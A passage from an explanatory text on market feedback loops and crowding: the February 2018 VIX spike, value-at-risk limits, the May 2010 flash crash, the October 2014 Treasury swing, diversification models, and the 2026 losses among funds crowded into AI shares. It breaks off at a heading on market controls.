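On Monday 5 February, the S&P 500 fell 4 percent after strong US wage growth figures, and the VIX jumped 20 points, its largest daily rise since the 1987 crash. *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), an analysis by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes what happened that afternoon. The VIX had been rising since the previous trading day, so traders knew that both kinds of product would have to buy just before 16:15. Some apparently began bidding up the futures at around 15:30. The higher price forced the products to buy more, which raised the price again. At 16:08, 115,862 contracts changed hands in one minute, roughly a quarter of the entire market. XIV, one of the inverse products, lost 84 percent of its value and soon closed.

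These products held only about $4 billion at the end of 2017, but their orders were large compared with the VIX futures market. They also affected shares, because dealers who sold them VIX futures hedged by selling S&P 500 futures, which pushed share prices down.

BIS estimated that the VIX rose far more than expectations of future volatility did, and concluded that the products' trading was a key factor. In *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, a post on the Bank of England staff's blog, Maizels (2018) more cautiously linked "some of the rise" to the products. She noted that volatility in currencies and interest rates had moved much less, as one would expect if much of the jump came from trading in the VIX itself. Central Bank News (2018) reported that Claudio Borio, then head of BIS's monetary and economic department, saw a resemblance to portfolio insurance in 1987. The 2018 case is clearer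 because the products had to publish their rules, so anyone could calculate their orders in advance.

### Limits on measured risk

Some rules respond to volatility instead of price. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in a hundred, and many banks and funds must keep it below a fixed limit. A $1 billion portfolio with normally distributed returns and a daily standard deviation of 1 percent has a value-at-risk of about $23 million, which is within a limit of $25 million. If volatility doubles, value-at-risk rises to about $47 million, and the owner has to sell nearly half the portfolio to get back under the limit.

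According to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Danielsson and colleagues showed in 2004 that such limits make prices more volatile when everyone is subject to them. When the first institutions reach their limits and sell, prices move, which raises measured volatility and pushes other institutions over their limits. Even if one bank holds airline shares and another holds shares in power companies, both have to sell if volatility rises across the market. The limits also remove possible buyers, because an institution that has reached its limit can't take on more risk, however cheap the shares have become.

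Volatility-control funds follow a similar rule. They aim for a constant level of volatility, say 10 percent a year, and divide that target by the market's measured volatility to decide how much to hold in shares. If the market's volatility goes from 10 to 20 percent, they sell half their shares. Sharp price rises also add to measured volatility, so these funds may sell in a rising market.

They sold about $400 billion of shares between mid-October and late November 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*. Daily moves in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, had reached 3 to 6 percent amid worries about trade and the value of AI companies. In a Citadel Securities model reported in Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities sees US equity rebound as hedge funds rebuild exposure*, a fund with a 10 percent volatility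 target would have cut its shares from 96 percent of its assets to 35 percent. Under the simple rule, that cut corresponds to a rise in measured volatility from about 10 percent to nearly 29 percent.

Figures like these mostly come from models of what a typical fund should be doing, and different models can give conflicting results. On 25 November Hedgeweek reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that trend-following funds, which buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, would sell $68 billion of shares over the next five trading days. In the Citadel Securities model, these funds had started buying on 23 November and bought $13.5 billion that day.

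### Who buys

The usual reply to these arguments is that someone bought every share the funds sold. If enough investors without a selling rule see a lower price as a bargain, they absorb the selling and the loop stays weak. In the worked example, funds with $125 billion of common holdings sold $5 billion for each 1 percent fall. If outsiders buy $3 billion for each 1 percent fall, net sales are $2 billion, and g drops from 1 to 0.4.

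November 2026 is good evidence for this reply. At the price impact assumed in the example, $400 billion of sales would have taken 80 percent off share prices, and nothing close to that happened. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity exposure for fifth week as inflows hit $150bn* reported that exchange-traded funds and mutual funds took in $150 billion in a month while hedge funds reduced their holdings for five weeks in a row. US companies had also authorised a record $1.65 trillion of share buybacks during the year. These outside buyers didn't prevent every sharp fall. The S&P 500 lost 3.6 percent on 20 November, when small investors also sold.

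Outside buyers need time, and the selling of 2026 was spread over about six weeks. In October 1987 companies also supported the market with plans to buy back more than $6 billion of their own shares, but the announcements that turned prices around came on Tuesday afternoon, a day after the crash. Futures had been available at bargain prices since Monday, but many share investors had no authority to buy them, and others stayed away because they feared the seller might fail before paying.

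## Buyers who withdraw: the flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the buyers of some American shares withdrew so completely that a few trades took place at one cent a share. They were gone for only a few minutes, whereas in October 1987 many potential buyers of cheap futures stayed away for a day. The largest seller that afternoon in 2010 was a mutual fund company that chose to sell as a precaution, so margin calls and leverage limits explain much less of this fall than of the earlier ones.

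### A lower price without more selling

Traders who normally quote prices withdraw liquidity when they cancel their orders, shrink them or move them further from the current price. Their withdrawal removes bids that would have met the extra sell orders from forced selling. If the two market makers with the highest bids in the first example cancel them, an investor who sells 100 shares gets $49.85 for each instead of $50.00. If the third market maker cancels too, the investor gets whatever the next bidder will pay, however low.

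The two can make each other worse. When buyers withdraw, the price impact of every dollar sold rises, and so does the feedback strength, g. If enough buyers leave to double the price impact, a g of 0.4 becomes 0.8, and a 1 percent shock grows into a 5 percent fall instead of a 1.67 percent one.

Records of standing orders help distinguish forced selling from a withdrawal of buyers, because the total of those orders, called the market's depth, collapses in a withdrawal. The timing of the recovery also helps. After forced selling, prices should recover once the sellers have finished, but after a withdrawal they can recover while heavy selling continues, if the buyers have returned.

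### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) spent nearly five months reconstructing the afternoon's events. Their joint report, whose summary appears in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), begins with the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 then worth about $55,000.

Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow was down about 2.5 percent, and the standing bids for E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 the mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. The early-morning bids could have absorbed the whole order, but the bids at 2:30 covered less than two-thirds of it. New bids do normally arrive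 as sellers use up the old ones.

The company sold through a program set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The idea is that a busy market can absorb more selling, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts around. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then resell contracts to one another until volume reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400, even though no investor has decided to hold more. On 6 May the program sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a large order, using methods that also took account of price and time.

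The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly and rarely hold much for long. They together accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, while the program was still selling. The E-mini fell about 3 percent in those four minutes. Index arbitrageurs spread the fall to the stock market, as they had in 1987.

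In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of the heavy trading. They traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, so they supplied almost no lasting demand. Standing bids fell to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7 percent.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that the exchange designed it to halt a chain of sales that would otherwise move the price more than six index points. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the reopening price. The price steadied at once and soon began to rise. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

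The program kept selling until about 2:51. It sold some 35,000 contracts before the pause and about 40,000 after it, in less than half the time and while the price was rising. Its faster selling no longer pushed the price down because buyers had returned. This is the best evidence that a shortage of buyers, and not only the size of the order, produced the worst of the fall.

### Shares at one cent and at $100,000

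Individual shares began to collapse at about 2:45, just as the futures were about to recover. Many firms that quote share prices had set their systems to stop trading if prices moved beyond a fixed limit, so that staff could check what was happening. The fall in futures had pushed share prices past those limits, so the systems stopped trading.

The staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. Some suspected that the prices on their screens were errors. Others feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet, since so many kinds of securities had fallen at once. Some market makers returned with worse prices or smaller orders, and a significant number left altogether. Those that switched to manual trading could follow only some of their usual stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

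They also had reason to fear that exchanges would later cancel some of their trades. The exchanges eventually cancelled trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40 p.m. Suppose a market maker bought 1,000 shares of a $30 stock at $10 and quickly resold them at $20, for a profit of $10,000. The exchanges would cancel the purchase but not the sale, so the firm would have to buy 1,000 shares at $30 to deliver what it had sold at $20, and it would lose $10,000 instead.

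Meanwhile, more sell orders reached the exchanges. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a share falls to a given price, and the falling prices triggered them. Some firms that usually buy these investors' shares themselves began sending the orders to the exchanges instead.

Some orders found no genuine bid and met only stub quotes, which are prices at which nobody expects to trade. A market maker required to quote prices at all times could meet that duty with a bid of one cent and an offer of $100,000. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds because their prices were so extreme. But over 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. Most shares fell sharply and recovered, and only those that had lost nearly all their buyers traded at absurd prices.

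### What each group of traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with a code for each of more than 15,000 accounts. E-mini traders have no official roles, so the researchers sorted the accounts by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least 10 contracts on one of the first three days, ended those days with an average net position of at most 5 percent of its trading volume, and strayed very little from that position during the day. They called the 16 most active intermediaries "high-frequency traders" and the rest "market makers". The figures for fundamental buyers and sellers in the table come from the regulators' report.

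| Group | How the group traded | What it did as prices fell on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders (16 accounts) | Like market makers, but about 30 times as often | Bought at first, then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause |
| Market makers (about 190 accounts) | Bought and sold all day, with small net positions | Bought, and kept what they had bought until after the pause |
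| Fundamental sellers | Ended the day with net sales of at least 15 percent of their trading | Sold over 80,000 contracts, net of purchases |
| Fundamental buyers | Ended the day with net purchases of at least 15 percent of their trading | Bought about 50,000 contracts, net of sales |
| Opportunistic traders | Held larger positions for longer than intermediaries; included arbitrageurs | Bought most of the contracts that fundamental buyers didn't |
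| Small traders (over 6,000 accounts) | Traded fewer than 10 contracts a day | Too small to matter |

Fundamental sellers had sold about 30,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers wanted. High-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and market makers never held more than 1,500. Those limits are enough on an ordinary day, when a buyer usually arrives soon after a seller. On 6 May the surplus was more than five times the two limits combined.

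Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether the two groups had changed their behaviour by measuring how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second. Market makers generally bought as the price fell, while high-frequency traders sold as it fell and bought as it rose. High-frequency traders were also good at trading just ahead of others. On the three days before the crash, they placed 34 percent of all the orders that accepted an offer to sell, but 58 percent of those that took the last 100 contracts before the offered price rose. During the fall on 6 May, the market makers' pattern changed, but the high-frequency traders' did not change significantly.

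In an earlier draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but that their response to the selling had made it worse. The published version omits that conclusion and reports only that the traders' sale of 2,000 contracts coincided with further large price falls. The two versions are compatible, because firms that always sell after a few minutes can deepen a fall without doing anything unusual. A test of any one firm's program on a normal day would probably have found no fault in it.

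The study's data contain only completed trades, so they would not show a firm cancelling all its bids. The fall also lasted only about 800 seconds, which left little time to detect a change in behaviour. There is good evidence that high-frequency traders bought too little to stop the fall, but weaker evidence that they carried on as usual.

### The large order and the spoofer

The regulators didn't name the mutual fund company, but MarketWatch reported that Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas, had been widely blamed. In a statement in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company replied that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily and that the E-mini had risen during its selling. The E-mini rose only during the part of the selling that came after the pause. Whether the order was small enough to absorb easily depends on what it is compared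 with. At 75,000 contracts, it was less than 2 percent of that day's trading, and the square-root formula that Sato and Kanazawa fitted to Tokyo shares predicts that such an order would move the price by only about a tenth of a normal day's range. But the order was also 50 percent larger than all the bids standing when it began.

How aggressively the program sold is also in dispute. Nanex, a market data company, argued that it only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, which would have put less pressure on the price than selling to whoever was bidding. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen later found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

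The strongest evidence for blaming the seller is that, without the program's 35,000 contracts, fundamental buying would have exceeded fundamental selling before the pause. Fundamental sellers would have sold a little over 45,000 contracts, and fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. But removing any other 35,000 contracts sold in those minutes would also have eliminated the excess selling, and some of the buyers came only because the price had dropped. The order was probably necessary for a crash of that size at that moment, but it was not sufficient, since the rest of the order went through without harm minutes later.

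In 2015 US authorities named another possible contributor to the crash, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They charged him with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to make supply or demand look larger than it is. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May he had false sell orders worth up to about $200 million standing in the E-mini market, at times more than a fifth of all sell orders there. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

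The plea established that he had deceived other traders, but not that he had caused the crash. According to the authorities, he withdrew the false orders at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall. If the orders had been holding the price down, removing them should have helped it rise. They may have hurt the market earlier, by scaring buyers away for more than two hours while its depth shrank. But he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash, so at most he seems to have weakened a market that was already short of buyers.

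### A round trip in US government bonds

On 15 October 2014 similar disorder hit the market for US Treasury bonds, the most liquid government bond market in the world, but this time investigators found no order that had caused it. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. the yield on the ten-year bond fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so the price jumped by a little under 1.5 percent and then dropped. Over the whole day the yield moved within a range of 0.37 points. The daily range had been wider on only three days since 1998, all of them days of major policy announcements.

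The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint study by the staff of five agencies, examined the obvious possible causes of the jump. Retail sales figures had been slightly disappointing, but they came out at 8:30, an hour before the jump. Many leveraged funds had bet on higher interest rates and were closing those bets, the kind of crowded exit that hurt the quantitative funds in 2007. They did most of this in the preceding two weeks, though, and traders' net positions changed only modestly during the 12 minutes. Several large trades took place that morning, but none was unusual in size, and the staff found no sign that a large order had directly caused the jump.

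They did find that depth had fallen dramatically in the hour before it. Banks then quoted worse prices, and for a time they offered almost no bonds for sale. Treasury & Risk's *Banks called out for treasuries volatility* (2015) puts that period at six minutes. High-speed trading firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but cut the quantities, and they accounted for most of the lost depth. Since prices were rising, the missing traders at first were sellers, so withdrawal can drive a price up as well as down.

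Trading volume reached a record that day, and trading remained possible throughout. An observer who watched only volume, or only the high-speed firms' prices, would have thought the market was healthy.

One plausible explanation is a feedback loop that doesn't require a large order. Prices become more volatile, firms reduce their orders to limit their risk, each remaining trade then moves the price further, and the extra volatility leads firms to reduce their orders again. The early loss of depth fits this account, but the staff called their findings preliminary and couldn't say why the jump began at 9:33 or why it reversed. The market for the bonds themselves had no circuit breakers, yet prices came back within minutes, so the E-mini's recovery after its five-second pause in 2010 doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

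### Safety pauses that coincide

Traders stayed away from falling markets long before trading was automated, but automation makes them leave faster and closer together in time. Suppose twenty firms each bid for 500 shares of a $40 stock, and each has set its system to stop bidding after a fall of somewhere between 2 and 6 percent. After a 3 percent fall, some firms have stopped, but the others still bid for thousands of shares. After a 7 percent fall in a few minutes, all twenty systems have stopped as intended, and with none of the firms bidding, an investor who sells 100 shares may get one cent for each.

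The limits in this example differ from firm to firm. The regulators found that real firms also varied, using different combinations of signals to decide when to pause. This variety helps in a moderate fall, but a large enough shock exceeds every firm's limits. The firms also often take their signals from the same prices, so a disruption in the futures market can affect all of them.

The five-second halt in Chicago stopped everyone, which gave buyers time to enter orders before the next sale. When a market maker pauses only its own system, investors can go on selling to whoever is left. On 6 May the mutual fund company's program had no price limit, and small investors' stop-loss orders added sales because prices had dropped.

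Trading systems also took much longer to restart than to stop. A system could withdraw its bids in a fraction of a second, but people had to check data, positions and losses before letting it trade again. Most share prices did not return to normal until about 3 p.m., 15 minutes after the futures began to recover.

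## Why funds crowd, and what they learned about measuring it

Fund managers learned in August 2007 that a well-chosen position can still lose money if too many others hold it. Many have since tried to measure crowding before it hurts them. Even so, funds with quite different methods lost money on the same days in October 2026. Crowding persists because the decisions that lead to it are mostly sensible and no single fund can see how large the crowd is.

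### Sensible choices that converge

Quantitative funds study much the same data and hire people who learned the same statistical methods. Once a researcher publishes a pattern that predicts returns, anyone can trade on it. Chincarini, Lazo-Paz and Moneta (2023) note that this kind of investing has grown partly because of new products, such as exchange-traded funds built around well-known patterns. Through these funds, an ordinary saver can now own much the same value or momentum portfolio as a hedge fund.

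Funds also crowd because they imitate successful competitors. When a fund does well, investors ask other managers for something similar, and rivals hire its staff, who bring their methods with them. Businesses may similarly all choose the AI model with the best record.

Managers' pay depends partly on how they compare with rivals, so a manager who thinks AI shares are overpriced may well buy them if every rival owns them. If the manager avoids the shares and they rise 20 percent, the fund falls behind and some clients leave. If the manager buys the shares and they fall 20 percent, clients lose money but have no obviously better fund to move to.

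Lenders narrow the choice further, because a prime broker lends more against shares that are steady in price and easy to sell. Funds that want high leverage therefore tend to prefer the same kinds of shares. If the broker later tightens its terms, many of its clients need cash at the same time.

Common risk software spreads errors as well as habits. If one supplier's model wrongly rates a portfolio as safe, it will look safe to all of that supplier's customers. *A simulation of the insurance industry* studies this problem among insurers, which under European rules rely on certified risk models from a handful of firms. In the simulation, insurers default more often when the industry uses too few models.

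### An unknown number of rivals

A fund could in theory adjust for crowding by holding less of whatever others hold. Stein argued in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency* (2009) that it often can't, because it doesn't know in real time how many others are using the same model.

The difficulty is greatest for strategies that include no separate estimate of what a share is worth. A value investor who compares prices with earnings can tell when earlier buyers have bid up a share, because it no longer looks cheap. A momentum investor buys because the price has risen, and the share looks just as attractive whether good news or other momentum investors caused the rise.

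*Crowding and Tail Risk in Momentum Returns* (Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke, 2020) models this argument with three kinds of investor. Informed investors know the news. Momentum investors see only the price and try to infer the news from it. The rest ignore the news and trade against any change in price.

Suppose the news makes a share worth 10 percent more. Informed investors control 20 percent of the money, and momentum investors believe that they themselves control 30 percent. If they are right, the price rises by half the value of the news, or 5 percent. They therefore double whatever rise they see to estimate what the news is worth. But their own buying is part of the rise, and if they control more money than they believe, they mistake one another for informed investors. With m as their actual share of the money, the model gives

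price rise = value of the news × (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 − m)

| Momentum investors' actual share of the money | Price rise on news worth 10% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3% |
| 30% (as they believe) | 5% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 45% | 20% |

In the last row, the price rises twice as far as it should. Momentum investors take the 20 percent rise as a sign of news worth 40 percent and keep buying, while the informed investors sell. When everyone learns the true value, the price drops and the momentum investors lose heavily. A crowd ten points larger than expected doubles the rise, although one ten points smaller has little effect.

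Barroso and colleagues then ask what happens if momentum investors understand all this. These investors would buy less after a very large price rise, because a big crowd is more likely to have caused it than very good news. In the model, this removes the crashes. So a fund may be able to protect itself without knowing the size of the crowd, as long as it treats an extreme price as a warning.

Stein also worried that each fund may borrow more than is best for the group, even with better information about the crowd. When a fund decides how much to borrow, it considers its own risk of forced sales but not the losses those sales would cause other funds.

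### Two banks and two assets

Spreading money over many investments protects an investor against trouble in any one of them, but it can also make investors' holdings more alike. In *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, Wagner (2010) showed that diversification can make each bank safer while making a joint failure more likely.

Suppose two banks each own one asset. Each asset will be worth between nothing and $100 million, with every value equally likely and the two values independent. A bank fails if its asset is worth less than $10 million. Each bank has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent.

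Now suppose the banks swap half of their assets, so that each owns half of both. A bank then fails only if the two assets together are worth less than $20 million, which has a 2 percent chance. Each bank is a fifth as likely to fail as before, but because they own the same things, they always fail together, and the chance of a joint failure has doubled to 2 percent. For example, if one asset is worth $3 million and the other $15 million, both banks fail, although one would have survived without the swap.

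The banks could also swap less than half. The formulas that Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, derive for Wagner's model give these results:

| Part of its asset each bank swaps | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 3.1% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% |

A 20 percent swap gives each bank most of the protection of a full one and adds little to the risk of a joint failure. A joint failure can do extra damage, for instance because no healthy bank remains to take over the lending. On these figures, the 20 percent swap is better for society if that extra damage is more than three times the damage from a single failure. The banks don't bear the extra damage, so they would still choose to swap half.

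*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) studied the same conflict with more banks and more assets. Each bank does best by spreading its money evenly across all the assets. But if simultaneous failures are especially harmful, society does better when banks diversify in different ways.

An example with three banks and three assets of the kind above shows the conflict. If every bank owns a third of each asset, each has a 0.45 percent chance of failing, and they all fail together. If each bank instead owns a different pair of assets, the chance that all three fail drops to 0.2 percent. But each bank's own chance of failing rises to 2 percent, more than four times as high, so no bank would choose this arrangement voluntarily.

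Cadenas and colleagues object that banks and regulators usually measure risk by the size of possible losses, for example with value-at-risk, rather than by the chance of joint failure. An equal swap leaves the two banks together owning the same two assets, so their combined losses are just as likely as before. The arithmetic is right, but it treats the two banks as one. If one asset is worth $5 million and the other $60 million, the total is a healthy $65 million whether or not a bank has failed. Wagner's argument is about whether losses fall on one bank or on both, which a combined figure can't show.

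The example also leaves out price impact, so being alike probably costs funds more than it costs these banks.

### Ways to measure a crowd

The most direct method is to compare what funds own. Large investment managers in the United States must list their holdings of American shares every quarter. If one manager has 6 percent of its portfolio in a company's shares and another has 4 percent, they overlap by 4 percent there, and adding up the overlaps shows how alike the two portfolios are. The lists leave out short positions and borrowing. Managers also have 45 days after the quarter ends to file the lists, and by then a fast-trading fund may have replaced all the holdings on its list.

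Barroso and colleagues used these filings to find institutions that regularly bought shares whose prices had recently risen. The strategy earned less on average after more money followed it, as expected when more investors compete for the same profits. But crowding didn't predict crashes, and if anything, momentum returns were steadier when the strategy was crowded. Institutions also tended to pull back when the danger of feedback was high, much as the model's rational investors do. Barroso and colleagues conclude that crowding by itself doesn't explain momentum crashes.

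A second measure, days-ADV (ADV stands for average daily volume), is the value of investors' holdings in a share divided by the average value of that share traded per day. It shows how many days the investors would need to sell their holdings if they did all the selling in the market. For the ten funds in the earlier example, that is five days, or fifty if their sales made up only a tenth of daily trading.

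Swedroe reports in *Crowded Trades & Tail Risk* that hedge funds' holdings rose from about 18 days of trading volume in 2004 to 26 in 2016. If the funds' sales made up a tenth of daily volume, selling the 2016 holdings would take 260 days, about a year of trading. It could take even longer in a crisis, because past volume is a poor predictor of who will buy when many funds sell, as the flash crash of 2010 showed.

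Brown, Howard and Lundblad (2022), in *Crowded Trades and Tail Risk*, sorted almost 6,000 shares into five groups by how crowded they were with hedge funds. The most crowded group earned the highest returns on every measure they tried. In a summary of the paper, they add that crowded shares fell further than others during market distress, which helps explain why some funds suffered unusually large losses.

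The high returns may be a reward for that risk, but hedge funds may also choose good shares, or their buying may have pushed the prices up. Whatever the reason, even a manager who could measure crowding would have given up some of the best returns available by avoiding crowded shares.

Brown and colleagues asked what happens to crowded shares when the whole market is in trouble, while Barroso and colleagues asked whether crowding leads to crashes in general, which helps explain why they seem to disagree. Brown and colleagues also studied hedge funds, which often borrow heavily, whereas Barroso and colleagues studied institutions that file holdings, including many pension and mutual funds that don't. Both results fit the view that crowding makes a bad event worse without causing it. In August 2007, too, crowding led to losses only in combination with borrowed money and a first seller.

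Lou and Polk tried to detect the crowd from prices alone in *Comomentum*, a paper first circulated in 2013. They took the shares a momentum strategy would hold and measured how closely their returns moved together, after removing the effects of the overall market and other common factors. An airline and a drug company have little in common, so if their shares keep rising and falling together, one explanation is that the same funds are buying and selling both. Momentum profits tended to reverse later when this "comomentum" was high, but not when it was low.

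This method is more up to date than quarterly filings, and it covers short selling and funds that don't file. But it can suggest that stocks share owners when they are only reacting to the same news. For example, chipmakers and the power companies that supply data centres may move together because both depend on AI spending.

Barroso and colleagues tested a different price-based measure, the gap in past returns between winning and losing shares. When they removed the part related to institutional crowding, the rest predicted crashes just as well. A measure based on prices may therefore give useful warnings without measuring crowding.

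Short interest, the number of a company's shares that investors have sold short, measures the short positions that the filings omit. American exchanges publish it twice a month. Dividing it by daily trading volume gives the number of days that short sellers would need to buy back those shares. *Days to Cover and Stock Returns* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2015) found that shares with a high figure went on to earn lower returns than others. Short sellers as a group were therefore mostly right, and a fund that avoided the crowd would again have given up profits.

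The figure doesn't show who the short sellers are or why they sold. A fund that owns a company's convertible bonds may short its shares as a hedge, and it has no reason to panic if the price rises. Someone who has simply bet against the company has a reason to panic, because the possible loss is unlimited.

Prime brokers have the most complete view of crowding, because they see each client's long and short positions every day and how much the client has borrowed. But a large fund usually spreads its business over several brokers, so each sees only part of its portfolio. Brokers publish totals rather than individual positions, which makes it hard for outsiders to test how well the data predict losses. Their reports may even cause the sell-offs they are meant to warn of, if many clients learn on the same morning that a share is crowded and the cautious ones all sell.

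### Limits on positions, borrowing and losses

A fund can use these measures to limit its positions, for example to what it could sell within five days. But in setting the limit, it has to account for other investors' holdings of the same share, which it can only estimate.

Funds don't seem to have permanently reduced their borrowing after 2007. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes hedge fund leverage as still high by historical standards. But funds do cut their borrowing quickly after losses. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses* reported such cuts in autumn 2026, after both human stock pickers and computer-run funds lost money. If funds with the same positions cut their borrowing together, they repeat the pattern of August 2007 on some scale.

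Multi-strategy firms, which divide their money among many separate trading teams, commonly limit how much each team may lose before it must close its positions. These limits stop one team from ruining its firm, but they can also make teams at several firms close their positions at the same time.

Suppose twenty teams at rival firms each own $1 billion of the same shares, and every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.2 percent. If each team must sell after a 5 percent loss, a fall of that size makes them all sell, and their sales deepen it to 9 percent. Now suppose the firms become more cautious and lower the limit to 3 percent. A 3 percent fall, which happens far more often, now makes everyone sell and becomes a 7 percent fall. Because the price drops while they are selling, the teams lose about 5 percent on average, rather than the 3 percent their firms intended.

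Different loss limits would spread the sales out, but perhaps less than one would hope. In a 2004 model of self-imposed loss limits, Morris and Shin showed that a trader who is still within his own limit may sell anyway, because he knows that others may be close to theirs and that he will get a worse price if he sells after them. Depositors in a bank run likewise withdraw because they fear that others will withdraw first.

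### Losing together in 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, quantitative stock funds lost money gradually over several weeks as American stocks that many of them had shorted rallied. The broad market was rising, so the main indexes didn't reflect the funds' losses, just as they hadn't in 2007.

The losses of 2026 affected more kinds of fund. Goldman Sachs, a large prime broker, tracks three styles of hedge fund: fundamental long/short funds, whose managers pick shares by studying companies; systematic long/short funds, which follow computer-run rules; and multi-strategy funds. According to Goldman data summarised in *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), the three styles never all lost more than 0.8 percent on the same day between the Covid crisis and the end of 2025. In 2026 they did so on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October.

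A fourth such day followed within a week, on 22 October. Fundamental funds lost 1.4 percent, systematic funds 1.3 percent and multi-strategy funds 1.9 percent, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer broadest daily losses since Covid as tech stocks tumble*. More than two-thirds of hedge funds lost money that day.

The count depends on the threshold Goldman chose. The 22nd was the first day since the pandemic on which all three styles lost more than 1 percent, so with a 1 percent threshold the count would have been zero until then. The day was unusual because all three styles did badly at once, although none had a record loss. Fundamental funds had done worse in July, systematic funds had had two worse days since December 2023, and multi-strategy funds had lost more in a day during the tariff sell-off of April 2025.

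The obvious common factor was AI. Hedge funds had bought AI-related shares since early 2025, and the trade was profitable for most of that time. Asia-focused stock pickers were up more than 40 percent for the year at their peak in late June. In October, a high US inflation figure raised expectations of further interest rate rises, which hurt companies spending heavily on data centres. Hedge funds were net sellers of Goldman's basket of about 100 AI-related shares on all five trading days from 8 to 14 October. Bruno Schneller of the investment firm Erlen Capital Management said that much of the industry had been trading "the same underlying theme, even when portfolios look very different on paper".

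Funds that make the same bad bet lose together even if none of their sales affects the others, so the shared losses don't prove that funds leaving crowded positions caused them. But a general fall in shares can't explain all of the losses. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* reported that an index of market-neutral funds lost 2.48 percent in October, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500 lost 0.87 percent. By comparison, the market-neutral index that Khandani and Lo used fell 0.39 percent in August 2007.

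Funds also appear to have been closing positions on 22 October. Their most concentrated shorts came under further pressure late that day even though technology shares were falling sharply, as one would expect if funds were buying back their shorts while selling the shares they owned.

The strongest evidence against the crowding explanation is that prices didn't recover within days, as they had in August 2007. The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 percent on 5 November, its largest daily drop since March 2020, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026). Investors were reconsidering how much AI companies would earn and whether governments would intervene. Selling by crowded funds probably made the fall steeper, but much of it seems to have happened because investors changed their minds about what the shares were worth.

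Funds' results also differed widely. In October the multi-strategy firm Balyasny lost 3.4 percent, its peer Millennium lost 2.3 percent, and the AI-focused Value Aligned Research Advisors lost 33 percent. But Citadel's main multi-strategy fund gained 1.7 percent and D. E. Shaw's gained 0.7 percent. It is not publicly known whether the funds that gained had measured crowding better or held different positions.

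Hedge funds also appear to have made a crowded exit from government bonds. The Bank of England reported that, in many government bond markets, hedge funds with relatively high leverage use similar strategies in several countries at once. Its market contacts suggested that deleveraging by these funds had contributed to the rise in French yields, and so to the fall in French bond prices. Doubts about France's politics and public finances had also pushed yields up, and the Bank didn't estimate how much each contributed.

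The effect on other markets was limited, even though funds used similar strategies in several countries and a fund that lost on French bonds could have raised cash by selling British ones. The British government bond market kept working well, and the gap between buying and selling prices there stayed within its historical range. The Bank still expects that in a severe crisis, sales by highly leveraged funds could disrupt markets and pass losses on to the banks that lend to them.

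## Circuit breakers and kill switches in markets

No fund can see how many others share its positions, but an exchange can stop trading without knowing who holds what. A circuit breaker halts or limits trading for everyone on a venue once prices cross a preset threshold. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the 1987 crash and price bands for single securities after the 2010 flash crash. Brokers and trading firms also use controls that stop a single order or firm without stopping everyone else.

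### Four controls

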